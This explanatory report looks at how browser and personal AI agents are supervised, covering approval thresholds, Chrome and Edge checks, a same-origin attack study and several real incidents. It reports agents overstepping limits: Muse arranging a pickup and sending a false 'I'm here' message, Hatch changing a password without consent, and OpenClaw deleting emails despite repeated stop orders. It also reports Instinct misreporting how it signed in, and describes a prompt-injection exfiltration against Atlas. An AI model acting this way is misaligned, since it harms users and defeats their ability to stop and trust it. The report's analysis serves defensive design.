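Whether a question is worth the interruption depends on how likely the invitation is to be wrong as well as on the harm it could do. Let p be the chance that it is wrong, L the cost of a wrong invitation, d the chance that the user notices the error when asked, and c the cost of answering. The agent should ask if

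p × d × L > c.

Suppose the user would spend half an hour apologizing for a wrong invitation and checking what the contractor opened. Suppose also that answering a question takes her 10 seconds, and that she catches 80% of errors when asked. Then asking is worthwhile if p, the chance that the invitation is wrong, is above 10 / (0.8 × 1,800), or about 1 in 144. If there are two Danas and the agent can't tell which one she meant, p is far above that threshold. Even if she specified the designer and the role, the agent should probably ask unless it gets more than 99.3% of such invitations right.

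For a change of display language that takes 30 seconds to reverse, the same calculation gives a threshold of about 42%, so the agent should ask only if it is close to guessing. WebGuard's labels help estimate L, and comparing the action with the user's words, as Veer does, helps estimate p.

That comparison can also determine what the question should show. Suppose the agent has selected the contractor but left the role set to administrator and missed a preselected box that adds new members to every future project.

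| Part of the invitation | What the user's words settle | What the question should show |
|---|---|---|
| Person: Dana, the contractor | "Dana" fits two people | Both Danas, with their employers and email addresses |
| Project: Launch | Enough, if there is only one launch project | The project, and the workspace if there are several |
| Role: administrator | Nothing | The available roles and what each allows |
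| Box: add to future projects | Nothing | Nothing, if the agent can clear the box first; otherwise a warning |
| Email to Dana | It follows from adding her | That it goes out immediately |

Besides checking for supporting words, the agent has to count how many people a name fits, because "Dana" supports an invitation to the contractor just as well as one to the designer. If the name fits more than one person, the agent should ask the user to choose between them instead of asking her to approve its guess. She can't choose by clicking "Yes" out of habit, and her answer gives the agent what it needs to finish the task.

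## Chrome and Edge: dividing approval between automated checks and the user

The calculation for Dana's invitation assumed that the user catches 80% of errors, no matter how many questions she has already answered. Approval fatigue may lower that share. If she catches 17% of errors, asking is worth 10 seconds of her time only if at least 1 invitation in 31 is wrong. If she catches 5%, at least 1 in 9 has to be wrong. Both percentages come from an experiment with a coding tool, described below. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026), a paper on coding agents, argues that sending more actions to a tiring reviewer can make an agent less safe. Google and Microsoft have designed browser agents in which software checks most steps and the user answers questions about a few.

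### How carefully people check

Much of the evidence on approval fatigue comes from coding tools, where an agent asks before it runs a command or changes a file. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of its coding agent approve 97% of permission requests. That figure is weak evidence of approval fatigue by itself, because most of the requests are probably harmless and a careful user would approve them too.

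In a more informative experiment, a research firm gave 1,053 paid testers a coding session and, partway through, replaced the text of one approval request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. The testers had no projects of their own at risk, which may have made them less careful than they would be at work.

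*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyses 290 reports about agents that work on files. In 80 of them, the user had let the agent act without asking for approval. In 31, the agent had asked an uninformative question, typically one that showed a command but not what it would do to the user's files.

*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) reports an experiment closer to browser use, in which 113 people from outside the software industry supervised a simulated assistant through a day of emails, travel and purchases. The assistant proposed 18 actions, 7 of which went beyond its instructions, such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass. One group decided on every action. For another, a model approved 8 actions and passed the other 10, including all 7 unrequested ones, to the participant. A third group set rules in advance for four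 kinds of action, but chose "ask me" for 81% of the rules.

| Who decided | Questions per person | Time spent | Unrequested actions that went ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| The participant, every time | 18.0 | 142 seconds | 40% |
| A model first, then the participant | 10.0 | 120 seconds | 46% |
| The participant's own rules, then the participant | 10.9 | 129 seconds | 60% |

The model in the second group flagged every unrequested action, yet participants approved nearly half of them. Asking fewer questions did not lead to more refusals, so fatigue can't fully explain the approvals. People also seem to approve things that sound useful. In the first group, 88% let the assistant call the airport to confirm a flight, but only 21% let it post publicly that the user was travelling. In a real account, approving a useful extra would be a legitimate choice. That 35% of the same group let the assistant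 read private messages is harder to explain.

These results suggest that OpenAI's estimate for Operator was optimistic. If Operator asks for confirmation before 92% of serious errors and the user stops 60% of those she is shown, confirmations would prevent about 55% of serious errors, rather than the 90% OpenAI estimated. If she stops only 13.6%, the rate in the coding experiment, they would prevent about 13%.

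Better questions may help less than one would hope. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies, each with 12 people, using Magentic-UI, an agent that can operate a browser. In the first, a participant believed an entry in the agent's log that it had added three items to a food order, when the cart contained only two. The last study tested a display that listed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. Participants found errors faster with it, but their overall accuracy hardly changed, and when they missed an error they were more confident that the agent was right. A question that specifies which Dana and which role would resemble this display, but it would appear before the action took effect, when the user can still prevent the mistake.

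Supervision can still help. In 14 of 16 tasks in *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (2025), people were less likely to fall for manipulative page designs when they supervised an agent. But they also focused on the agent's chosen path and paid less attention to the rest of the page, where a preselected box might be.

### Letting a model approve

Anthropic's coding tool has an auto mode, in which a separate classifier model reviews each action. The classifier is meant to block actions that are irreversible, destructive or aimed outside the user's environment. After a block, the agent usually looks for a safer way to continue or asks the user. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, the tool goes back to asking for approval.

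Auto mode blocked 89% of the dangerous commands in the experiment with paid testers. The testers caught only 6 commands that it missed, so the two together would have blocked just under 90%. A human who approves nearly everything adds little to even an imperfect automatic check.

Auto mode's miss rate depends on the test. It initially missed 12% of attacks designed by Apollo Research, an AI safety company, and 7% after improvements. Resilient Cyber's *The Human in the Loop Illusion* reports that in Anthropic's own benchmarks, auto mode missed 17% of real "overeager" actions and wrongly blocked 0.4% of ordinary ones. The overeager actions are probably the closest match to an agent giving Dana too much access.

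Anthropic also describes a case much like the role error. Someone asked Claude for read-only access to billing, and Claude tried to use a role with full administrative control. The classifier detected the mismatch, but it had a specific request to compare with the action, whereas "add Dana" doesn't mention a role. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* warns that the classifier may allow risky actions when the user's intention is ambiguous.

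All these auto mode figures are for coding, and Anthropic has a commercial interest in the comparison. Even so, it announced in October 2026 that auto mode would become the default for new sessions in most Claude apps on its Pro, Max and Team plans.

### Chrome's checks, step by step

Google described the design of its Chrome agent in December 2025, the month before release. *Architecting Security for Agentic Capabilities in Chrome* (Parker, 2025) identifies prompt injection as the main concern. A planning model reads the page and proposes an action, and several checks limit the damage if text on the page misleads the model.

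First, a separate Gemini model, the User Alignment Critic, checks whether the proposed action serves the user's goal. It receives a description of the action but not the page, so malicious text on the page can't reach it directly. If it rejects the action, it sends feedback to the planner, which tries something else. After repeated failures, the planner can return control to the user.

Suppose a comment on the project page leads the planner to try to connect an outside app. The critic should reject this, because the user only asked to add Dana. But it would probably accept an invitation to the contractor, because that fits the request. The critic can't read the page, which protects it from malicious text but also means it may not know that the site listed two Danas.

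Chrome also limits which origins (roughly, website addresses) the agent can use. In the full design, each task has one set of origins the agent may read and another where it may also click and type. A model that isn't given page content selects the relevant origins, and the browser enforces the selection. Chrome would hide everything else from the agent, including an unrelated advertisement embedded in a page. The first release was simpler and tracked only the origins where the agent could both read and act.

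If the agent writes a web address itself, Chrome checks that the address is already public, since an invented address could carry private data to an attacker. A classifier also scans each page for prompt injection while the agent plans its actions.

The limits on origins should stop the agent from pasting the project's salary sheet into a form on an unrelated site. They can't prevent it from choosing the wrong Dana, leaving the role on administrator or missing the preselected box, because those mistakes all happen on the project site, where the agent needs permission to act.

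Finally, Chrome asks the user for approval on three kinds of occasion:

- before the agent opens a site on a fixed list of sensitive sites, such as banks and medical services
- before it signs in with a password saved in Google Password Manager, which the model can't read
- before a purchase, a payment, a message or another consequential action

For the last group, Parker says only that the agent "will try to pause" and either get permission or ask the user to complete the step. In the Dana example, the user is already signed in and the project site is probably not on the sensitive list, so this pause is the only one likely to stop the invitation. To pause, the agent has to recognise that "Invite" sends a message and grants access. Parker gives no figure for how often it recognises such steps, so its recall can't be compared with Operator's.

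### Edge's checks

Microsoft relied more on restricting which sites the agent could use. Its *Considerations for Safe Agentic Browsing* (2025) describes the opt-in preview of Actions in Edge, released that October. By default, the agent could use only sites on Microsoft's list, but the user could approve others. In Strict Mode, the user had to approve every site.

A second model checked for signs that the agent had drifted from the task. In Microsoft's example, the agent pauses because Wikipedia "might not be related to this action" and asks whether to continue. The agent also asked for permission when it detected a sensitive context, such as email, banking or health.

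Fixed restrictions also stopped the agent from using saved passwords, downloading files, opening Edge's settings or changing a site's permissions. It therefore couldn't allow a site to send notifications, which Browser Use did automatically in the tests by Ukani and colleagues. The agent also couldn't turn off Strict Mode, since that is one of Edge's settings. This is an advantage over an agent that can remove its own approval requirements, as GPT-6 Astra did for a helper in OpenAI's simulation. But the restrictions don't cover the settings of a user's account on a website.

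| Check | What decides | Effect on Dana's invitation |
|---|---|---|
| Chrome: critic | A model | Should block an unrelated action, but may accept either Dana |
| Chrome: limits on origins | A model selects them; the browser enforces them | None while the agent stays on the project site |
| Chrome: sensitive sites | A fixed list | None unless the project site is listed |
| Chrome: saved passwords | The browser asks before sign-in | None if the user is already signed in |
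| Chrome: consequential actions | Largely a model's judgement | Could stop the invitation, if the agent recognises the step |
| Edge: permitted sites | A fixed list and the user's approvals | At most a question about the site |
| Edge: drift from the task | A model | Probably none, since the site is relevant |
| Edge: sensitive context | Detection of sensitive content | A question only if Edge treats the project as sensitive |
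| Edge: blocked browser functions | Fixed rules | None, because "Invite" is part of the web page |

The fixed rules are more predictable because text on a page can't override them. But they can't catch this mistake, because a rule can identify a bank's address or a request for a saved password, but not which Dana the user meant.

### Testing seven browsers

In *Agentic Browsers and the Same-Origin Policy*, Roesner and Kohlbrenner (2026) tested seven browsers with built-in or added agents in January and February 2026. The same-origin policy is the browser rule that stops a page on one site from reading or changing a page on another. It lets a user open a malicious site without exposing the bank account open in another tab. An agent that can read both sites and type into them could carry information from one to the other despite the policy.

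The two University of Washington researchers built test pages on separate domains and gave the agents matching prompts. Some pages contained frames, which display content from another page. The researchers tested ChatGPT Atlas without its agent mode separately, and the table leaves out those results.

| Browser | Read frames from another site | Read tabs from another site | Typed into a page for the user | Followed the page's instructions |
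|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT Atlas, agent mode | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Chrome with Gemini | Yes | With permission | Yes | No |
| Claude for Chrome | Yes | With permission | Yes | No |
| Perplexity Comet | Yes | No | Yes, except passwords | No |
| Brave Leo AI | No | With permission | No | No |
| Edge with Copilot | No | Yes | No | No |
| Firefox AI Mode | No | No | No | No |

Atlas was the only browser in which the researchers completed an attack. A malicious page displayed a frame from another site, along with instructions for the agent to include the frame's contents in its summary and then type the summary into a form. The form submitted automatically, sending the contents to the attacker. The attack also worked in the other direction, using a malicious frame to steal content from the page around it.

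Chrome, Claude for Chrome and Comet gave their agents enough access for the same attack, but the researchers didn't find a prompt injection that worked on them. They tried only a simple one, since finding better injections was not their aim. A malicious page with a working injection could also get the agent to submit a form on another site. For example, an agent asked only to summarise an article could send an invitation to the user's workspace.

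Chrome's result is surprising given Google's plan to hide unrelated frames from the agent. This may be because the first release was simpler and didn't have a separate set of origins for reading. Roesner and Kohlbrenner also point out that it is unclear how Chrome decides which origins are relevant, or how well that decision withstands malicious input.

Edge's result doesn't show that Microsoft's checks worked. Copilot said that it couldn't control elements on a page, so the researchers were probably testing it without the opt-in Actions feature, in which case it couldn't have invited the wrong person even without those checks. Edge was also the only browser whose agent read tabs from other sites without asking. Gifts from Microsoft partly funded the research.

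Roesner and Kohlbrenner argue that neither better-trained models nor more warnings will be enough, because models are unpredictable and people get used to prompts. They want browsers to track where information came from and restrict where it can go. *Same-Origin Policy for Agentic Browsers* (2026), a later paper, describes one such defence, SOPGuard. Its developers built it into BrowserOS, an open-source browser, and report that it enforced these restrictions with little delay while the agent remained useful. But it depends on a model to label information correctly, and weaker models did this less reliably.

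Roesner and Kohlbrenner recommend in their paper that users avoid agentic browsers for now. On their project page, they advise caution and single out Claude for Chrome because it can run its own code inside web pages.

### What users have now

The checks described for Edge are from the October 2025 preview, which Microsoft intended for testing and research. Microsoft was still testing two more defences against prompt injection and expected to adjust the restrictions as it learned how people used the agent.

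Google released auto browse, Chrome's agent, in January 2026 to US subscribers on its AI Pro and Ultra plans. *Google Expands Gemini In Chrome For US Subscribers With Auto Browse* (Kamil, 2026) reports that the agent asks for confirmation before purchases and social media posts. It reached Android phones in the US in August, again with confirmations before certain sensitive actions, according to *Android users just got one of Chrome's biggest Gemini upgrades* (Sood, 2026). In December, Google extended it to AI Plus subscribers in the US and India, according to *Chrome’s auto browse feature is coming to the cheaper AI Plus tier* (McNeal, 2026).

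Google advertises inviting people as one of the uses. BGR's *5 Big Changes Coming To Google Chrome In 2026* lists Google's example of managing favourite apartments on the property site Redfin and adding collaborators, which is much like adding Dana to a project.

Auto browse lets the user do something else while it works, whereas Operator's watch mode paused on sensitive sites when she left. Jacobs explains in *Google introduces agentic AI browsing to Chrome with "Auto Browse"* that Chrome alerts users when a task is finished or needs permission, and that several tasks can run at once. If auto browse asks about Dana's invitation, the user may not have seen the list with two Danas, so the question has to mention both.

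## Meta's Muse and Hatch: what a standing permission covers

A user can avoid most of an agent's questions by giving it a standing permission, which approves all later actions of one kind, usually with a button such as "always allow". But she approves those actions before she can see the person, price or message involved in each. In September 2026 a man in Toronto gave Meta's agent, Muse, this kind of permission, and a stranger came to his building at night to collect a keyboard.

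### The sale

Meta announced Muse on 8 September 2026. Axios' *Meta debuts Muse, its long-planned personal AI agent* (2026) describes a chat interface much like a text thread, with the agent running on a virtual machine in Meta's cloud that has its own browser. Muse keeps working after the user closes the app. Meta's *Introducing Muse* (2026) advertises that Muse can negotiate for people, for instance to get a higher price for a car they are selling.

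Matt Robb, who reviews consumer technology online, tried Muse on Facebook Marketplace, where people sell second-hand goods. In the Los Angeles Times' *He let Meta’s AI agent sell a keyboard* (2026), he says he went into it "like a guinea pig". He listed a Logitech keyboard and gave Muse his building's address as the pickup location. Muse then asked for one-time or permanent permission to message buyers, according to SMARTmania's *Chtěl prodat klávesnici, místo toho měl cizince u vchodu*, an article on a Czech technology site. He chose "Allow Always".

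Robb thought Muse would still ask him before it accepted an offer or gave out personal information, according to the Romanian news agency Mediafax, which summarises an Associated Press report. Instead, Muse accepted a buyer's offer, sent the buyer the address and arranged for him to collect the keyboard that evening.

NDTV Profit's *Facebook Marketplace Mishap* reconstructs the evening from screenshots that Robb posted. The buyer said he would come between 8 and 10 pm. He reached the building at about 9:15 and sent several messages, but nobody came down. At 9:27 Robb's account automatically replied "Yep I'm here!", although Robb was out. The buyer left at 9:38 and gave Robb a negative rating. He had driven 30 minutes to get there, according to TechRadar's *‘You gotta never do that again’*.

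Muse apologised to the buyer in Robb's name and only then told Robb what had happened, including that he had sold a keyboard. He replied, "Don't agree for pickup unless you check with me," and Muse replied that it wouldn't. The two men later made up, and the buyer came back to buy something else.

Robb's post on X is dated 27 September and describes the sale as that day's events, so the visit took place that evening or, if he posted after midnight, the evening before. Press accounts leave the price Muse agreed to unclear. NDTV Profit gives the listing price as CA$15, and Robb complained that Muse had accepted a "lowball" offer. The Indian newspaper Mint reports an offer of $600, but that is several times what such a keyboard costs new and doesn't fit Robb's complaint, so the figure is probably a mistake or belongs to another item.

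Most of the story comes from Robb's account and screenshots. According to EconoTimes' *Meta's Muse Arranged a Pickup After Seller Allowed Marketplace Replies* (2026), the Guardian also reviewed messages from the exchange and reported that the buyer waited about 20 minutes. Meta's public replies addressed what Robb had permitted, not whether the visit happened.

### Meta's explanation

Users choose which apps Muse can connect to and what it may do in each. For example, a user can let it read her email but not send any. Meta says that Muse checks with the user before sensitive actions, such as sending an email or making a purchase, and shows her a complete record of what it has done and plans to do.

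A second agent, Sentinel, runs separately from Muse on the same virtual machine and must approve anything Muse does before it reaches the internet. According to SiliconANGLE, Sentinel looks for an existing policy that authorises the action. If it can't find one, it sends the user a notification asking her to approve.

Unlike in Operator, a separate system, Sentinel, decides when to ask the user, and Muse can't override it. A standing permission is presumably one of the policies Sentinel checks for. After Robb chose "Allow Always", every message to a buyer would have matched that policy, so Sentinel would not have prompted him. A separate system can keep an agent within its permission, but it can't detect whether the user meant the permission to be that broad.

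David Singleton, who runs engineering for consumer products at Meta Superintelligence Labs, contacted Robb and replied to him publicly on X. According to Sood (2026), in *This Meta Muse incident is a scary warning about trusting AI agents*, he said Meta had looked into similar reports before and consistently found that Muse followed direct instructions and correctly asked for permission. He meant this as a defence of Muse, but if several users had complained about actions they had technically approved within three weeks of its release, its permission requests were probably unclear.

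Robb then went through the logs with Meta and learned that his permission covered a reply template containing the address he had entered. Singleton said the review had found "no breach of privacy controls". Robb says Meta plans to make the Marketplace permission prompt clearer.

In a separate case, Muse proposed a price $100 below the minimum its user had set. Mediafax reports that Meta did acknowledge this mistake, without further comment. Mint mentions an error in how a price was displayed, which may be the same incident.

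### Did Muse exceed its permission?

There is a reasonable case that it didn't. Robb asked Muse to handle enquiries about the keyboard, told it where buyers could collect the item and let it send messages without asking. A friend given the same instructions might well have told a buyer the address. Meta also advertises Muse as an agent that negotiates, so it isn't surprising that Muse made a deal.

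The opposing view is that permission to reply to buyers doesn't include permission to invite one of them over. In *Meta’s Muse sent a Facebook Marketplace buyer to a seller’s home*, written for the security company Malwarebytes, Arntz (2026) warns that an agent may treat permission to reply as including permission to invite. Mint's *Meta Muse AI shares user's address on marketplace* similarly distinguishes between authorising an agent to run a conversation and approving every decision it makes in it.

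Meta's case is strongest on the address, because Robb had entered it for buyers to use and anyone collecting the keyboard would eventually have needed it. He could still reasonably have expected to decide who received it and when.

The appointment is harder to defend. None of the accounts suggest that Robb had told Muse when he would be at home. Even an assistant with full authority to sell the keyboard would have needed to ask him that before agreeing to a time.

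The message saying he was there is the hardest to defend, because permission to send messages doesn't cover sending false ones. It probably also made things worse for the buyer, who waited another 11 minutes after receiving it. The buyer had given Muse no permission and couldn't tell which messages came from software. Robb suggested labelling them "Sent By Muse", which would at least have given the buyer a reason to doubt that anyone was home.

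Meta's finding and Robb's complaint are compatible. Muse had permission to send the messages, as Meta found, but Robb says he never meant to give it that much authority. He reviews technology for a living, so if he misunderstood the choice, many other users probably would too. His living also depends on an audience that enjoys stories like this one, but the logs he reviewed with Meta appear to support his account of what he clicked.

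### Hatch's password change

Meta had seen an agent take unwanted actions before it released Muse. Hatch was Meta's internal name for a consumer version of the open-source agent OpenClaw. The technology publication The Information reported on 24 August that Meta planned to launch Hatch within weeks, so Muse is probably the released version.

The account of Hatch's internal tests rests on The Information alone. Kumari, in *How AI agent risks are moving from developer sandboxes to consumers*, summarises its report. In August, a Meta employee reported that Hatch had accessed Gmail and then changed the password of an account on a health-tracking website without consent. In other tests, Hatch:

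- sent an email without the permission it should have obtained first
- moved Chase Travel points into a hospitality account instead of doing the expected task
- directed an employee to place an order on a scam website
- revealed a password stored in a Gmail account set up for the agent

Kumari doesn't say how many tests Meta ran, so these incidents can't be turned into a failure rate.

The password change is the most worrying for account security. Many websites let people reset a forgotten password through an emailed link, so an agent that can read a user's mailbox can take over accounts the user never connected to it. A reset link also bypasses the safeguard of asking for the current password. Kumari doesn't explain exactly how Hatch changed the password, but Meta's response suggests that it used such a link.

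Meta reportedly built a credential vault for password-reset links and two-factor codes, and added checks for fraudulent websites. It also built what The Information calls a "hard gate", which makes Hatch get approval before certain sensitive actions.

Hard gates are difficult to combine with standing permissions. If "always allow" can open a gate permanently, a user who is tired of questions may remove her own protection. One solution is to exclude some actions, such as changing a password, from standing permissions. The user would then have to approve each one, but most people change passwords so rarely that this should cause little approval fatigue.

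### Six ways to limit a permission

Robb could approve either one message or all of them. A permission could instead have limits, and the agent would act without asking only if an action fell within every limit. The table shows how each kind of limit, on its own, would have affected the keyboard sale and Dana's invitation, assuming the agent had picked the contractor and left the role set to administrator.

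| Limit | Example for the sale | Effect on the sale | Example for Dana | Effect on the invitation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| App | Anything on Marketplace | None | Anything on the project site | None |
| Kind of action | Answer questions, but ask before accepting an offer or arranging a visit | Muse asks, if it recognises the step | Edit tasks, but ask before inviting anyone | The agent asks |
| Object | The keyboard listing, but not the home address | Muse asks before sending the address | The Launch project only | None, if it has the right project |
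| Amount | No offer below a set price | Stops a low offer, but not the visit | No role above viewer | Stops the administrator role, but not the contractor |
| Recipient | Only buyers Robb has approved | Muse asks about this buyer | Only people at the user's company | Stops the contractor, but not the administrator role |
| Time | One day | None, because the buyer came within a day | Until the task ends | None, but later invitations need a new permission |

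Permission limited only by app is easy to understand but covers too much. On the project site, it would let the agent delete the project as well as invite either Dana. The Hatch incident shows that the permission can extend beyond the app, since an agent allowed to read a mailbox may gain control of other accounts.

Limits by kind of action work much better on some sites than others. The project site has a separate "Invite" button, so ordinary software can tell an invitation from an edited task. On Marketplace, an agent can answer a question, accept an offer or give out an address by typing into the same message box, so a rule that controls only who may send messages can't separate these actions. Something has to read each message and decide whether it commits the user to anything, which raises the problem of recall again.

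The address is an exception because Robb had typed it in himself. Simple software could hold any message containing that text until he approved it. It would miss a description such as "the tower next to the station", but it would have caught a template with the address in it.

A price limit works only if something enforces it. The user in the $100 case had set a minimum, and Muse still went below it. If the minimum is just one of the model's instructions, the model may not follow it. A separate program that checks each proposed price against the minimum would be more reliable, although it would first have to find the price in the message.

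Limits on the recipient suit Dana's invitation especially well. If the agent could invite only people at the user's company, it couldn't invite the contractor, even if it confused the two Danas. This rule wouldn't help if both of them worked there. On Marketplace almost every buyer is a stranger, so Robb would have to approve each one. Arntz recommends checking who can receive information from an agent, since "anyone who messages me" is a much larger group than the people a user has approved.

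An expiry date prevents forgotten permissions from causing trouble months later, but it wouldn't have helped Robb. A time limit that allowed pickups only during hours when he had said he would be at home would have been more useful. An expiry date also can't recover information the agent has already seen. Ebrahim Bagheri, a professor at the University of Toronto, told the Los Angeles Times that there is "no taking back" such data after a user withdraws access.

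### Combining the limits

Several limits together can leave very little room for error. With two Danas, two workspaces and three roles, the request to add Dana fits 12 possible invitations. Suppose the user wants the designer to join as a viewer:

- allowing only people at her company leaves 6
- allowing only the right workspace leaves 3
- allowing only the viewer role leaves 1

The agent could then send the invitation correctly without asking. But setting three limits takes about as much effort as inviting Dana by hand, so it saves work only if the same limits suit many later invitations, as they might for a manager who often adds colleagues to one project.

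A single extra question, asked before Muse agreed to a pickup, could have been enough for Robb. Suppose 20 people ask about a listing and Muse sends each of them five replies. If Robb had to approve all 100 replies, he would probably stop reading them carefully. If Muse asked him only about pickups, he might have to answer once or twice.

Such a question is easily worth the interruption. If the buyer's drive home took as long as his drive there, the failed pickup cost him 83 minutes, including the wait. With the earlier assumptions that a question takes 10 seconds to answer and that the user catches 80% of errors, the threshold is

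10 / (0.8 × 4,980) ≈ 1/400.

If more than one pickup in 400 would fail, for example because the seller is out, Muse should therefore ask first. That threshold counts only the buyer's time, not the risk of sending a stranger to someone's home. Robb could also answer easily and accurately, because he would know whether he would be home that evening.

The clearer prompt that Robb says Meta promised should help, especially if it mentions the address and the possibility of a visit. But a user who understands the prompt may still have to approve either all messages in advance or none. A better prompt would let him allow the agent to answer questions while he decides on offers and visits himself. It should probably offer this as the default instead of asking him to write his own rules, an approach that worked poorly in Yan's experiment.

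Robb eventually told Muse in the chat to check with him before agreeing to a pickup. None of the accounts say whether this became a policy that Sentinel enforces or remained a chat instruction. If it was only an instruction, "Allow Always" would still have let the next appointment through whenever Muse failed to follow it. Mediafax reports that Robb later cut back Muse's access to his apps considerably.

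## The deleted inbox: stopping an agent and finding out what it did

Robb eventually told Muse to check with him before agreeing to a pickup. A similar instruction had failed seven months earlier. In February 2026, Summer Yue, Director of Alignment at Meta Superintelligence Labs, told OpenClaw to confirm with her before acting on her inbox. It began deleting emails anyway, and the messages she sent from her phone did not stop it.

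### Three minutes of messages

Yue had asked the agent to look through the inbox and suggest what to archive or delete. Her instruction, quoted on the programmer Simon Willison's blog (2026), ended "don't action until I tell you to". OpenClaw worked through typed commands instead of web pages, but it was in the same position as a browser agent. It had full access to the mailbox, and her instruction was the only limit on what it could do there.

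Yue's screenshot shows her asking at 6:00 pm what the agent was doing. She told it "Do not do that" at 6:01, "Stop don't do anything" at 6:02 and "STOP OPENCLAW" at 6:03. The agent kept issuing commands throughout. In a note in one of them, it described a "nuclear option" of trashing everything older than 15 February that wasn't on its keep list. Another included an instruction to keep looping until everything old was gone.

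Yue ran to the Mac mini that was running the agent. IBTimes UK's *Meta AI Director Runs to Mac Mini Like She's 'Defusing a Bomb'* quotes her telling the agent afterwards that she couldn't stop it "until I killed all the processes on the host".

It is unclear how many emails Yue lost. Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails* says the agent deleted hundreds, while the AI Incident Database's *Summer Yue* page lists the case as an attempted deletion. Many were probably recoverable, since the commands refer to trashing emails and Google's *Restore a user's permanently deleted email* says Gmail keeps deleted messages in the Trash for 30 days. None of the accounts say what she recovered.

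### How an instruction can disappear

Yue blamed compaction. A language model can process only a limited amount of text at once, known as its context window. The window has to hold the user's request, the agent's commands and everything those commands return. When it is nearly full, the agent's software replaces the earlier conversation with a shorter version, a step called compaction. Yue said her real inbox was large enough to trigger compaction, and that the shorter version left out her instruction.

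Suppose the window holds 200,000 tokens (short pieces of text) and an average email takes up 500. The agent can then read at most 400 emails before compaction, so a test inbox with 50 emails would not trigger it. Yue had tried the same task for weeks on what she called a "toy" inbox, and said the agent's success there had made her overconfident. If that inbox was too small to trigger compaction, more testing on it would not have revealed the problem.

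A long task may need compaction several times. If each shortened version has a 95% chance of keeping the instruction, the chance that it survives ten rounds is

0.95¹⁰ ≈ 60%.

A summary of unfinished work will naturally include the goal and the emails still to be sorted, but a condition the user mentioned once, at the start, is easier to leave out.

Yue's explanation is plausible, but nobody seems to have confirmed it. Slashdot's *Meta AI Security Researcher Said an OpenClaw Agent Ran Amok*, which summarises a TechCrunch report, presents it as her belief. She had already searched the agent's instruction files and deleted every "be proactive" instruction she could find. She told another user on X that she might have missed one and hadn't figured this part out yet.

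The agent's explanation doesn't fit Yue's very well. The Daily Star's *OpenClaw goes rogue on Meta exec, deletes emails without permission* reports that the agent said it remembered the rule and had violated it. That reply is weak evidence, because Yue had just complained that the agent was deleting emails without her approval, and a model will readily agree that it broke a rule when the user says so.

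Compaction also can't easily explain why the agent kept deleting after she sent new messages telling it to stop. The software may have queued those messages until the agent finished what it was doing. In that case, the model wouldn't have seen them in time, however well it followed instructions.

### Keeping the rule outside the conversation

The agent then wrote the rule into its memory, according to The Daily Star. If the software reloads that memory after each compaction, the rule will no longer disappear, but the model might still not follow it. Software around the model can enforce the rule instead, by blocking deletions until the user approves them.

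| Where the rule is kept | After compaction | If the model disregards the rule |
|---|---|---|
| Only in the conversation | It may be missing | The agent deletes the emails |
| In a memory file | It returns when the software reloads the file | The agent deletes the emails |
| In software that checks each command | It still applies | The software holds the deletion until the user approves |
| In the agent's access to the mailbox | It still applies | The mail service refuses the deletion |

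The last arrangement would have suited Yue's request, since an agent with read-only access could have suggested which emails to delete and left the deleting to her.

Software that checks commands has to look at what each command would do. One command can contain a loop that deletes hundreds of emails, so approving it may approve all of those deletions. A better check would count the affected messages first and ask the user, for example, whether to move 312 emails to the Trash. The check also has to cover every route to the mailbox, because an agent that can run any command on a computer may find another way to delete the emails or even change the checking program.

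OpenClaw's developers have since worked on related problems. The Openclaw Newsletter says that version 2026.6.1 recovers more cleanly from interrupted commands and from the handoff after compaction. This should help the agent resume its work, but it doesn't necessarily preserve the user's limits on that work.

### What a working stop requires

Yue could message the agent from her phone but couldn't switch it off. Her messages went into the same conversation as her original instruction, so they would work only if the software delivered them and the model followed them. A stop button should act directly on the software that carries out the model's actions, so that nothing more is deleted even if the model issues another delete command.

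The cost of a slow stop depends on how quickly the agent works. One of the commands in Yue's screenshot searched for up to 20 emails at a time. Suppose the agent trashes 20 emails every 10 seconds. In the three minutes between her first message and her last, it would trash

20 × 180 / 10 = 360 emails.

If a stop takes effect before the agent's next action, the agent can delete only the rest of its current batch of 20 emails. But if the current action is a loop that covers the whole inbox, the agent may delete every old email before the stop takes effect. The software therefore has to split such loops into small batches or be able to interrupt them.

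Stopping between two actions can still leave a task half done. Suppose the agent has invited Dana the contractor to a project instead of Dana the designer. It removes the contractor to correct its mistake, but the user presses stop before it invites the designer, leaving neither on the project. The stop screen should list the steps the agent has completed, so the user knows she has to invite the designer.

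The button also has to work from any device. Yue was close enough to run to her computer, but someone on a train would have had to watch the deletions continue. With a cloud agent such as Muse, the user has no machine to shut down, and closing the app doesn't stop the agent.

If the button fails, the user needs to be able to withdraw the agent's access at the service itself, by disconnecting the agent or ending its session. This prevents further changes through that connection, but the agent may keep what it has already collected. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1675* describes this happening with Instinct, a personal assistant that people use by text message. Claire Vo, who founded an AI product company, disconnected Instinct from her Google account, but three hours later it summarised some of her emails. It had kept copies for later searches. The last stored email reportedly predated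 the disconnection, so the summary doesn't show that Instinct could still read her mailbox.

According to Fingerprint's *How to Detect Instinct’s AI Agent*, Instinct runs on a cloud computer with a browser, the user's connected accounts and stored credentials. Disconnecting Google wouldn't necessarily remove a password the agent had stored for another site. To be sure of shutting the agent out of that site, the user would have to change the password and end any open sessions.

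A service can also cut off an agent, but it may cut off the user too. Fingerprint recounts a CNN report about an investor who asked the agent Instinct to get him a table at a popular New York restaurant. Instinct contacted Resy, the booking service, "hundreds of times every hour of the day". Resy deactivated the investor's account, and he found out when he tried to log in. Resy later reinstated it. Fingerprint sells software for detecting agents, so it has an interest in such stories. The investor could have intervened earlier if he had seen a running list of the agent's requests.

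### The login code

In September 2026 Business Insider reported another problem with Instinct, based on a user's account. The user said the agent read a one-time login code from their email, then gave a false explanation of how it had signed in and only later gave the correct one.

Many services send a one-time code to check that the person signing in controls a particular phone or mailbox. Fingerprint says that when a site asks for such a code, Instinct texts the user for it. This gives the user a chance to refuse the sign-in. An agent that takes the code from the mailbox removes that chance, even if the user connected the mailbox only to have emails summarised. Hatch's access to Gmail raised the same concern about password-reset links.

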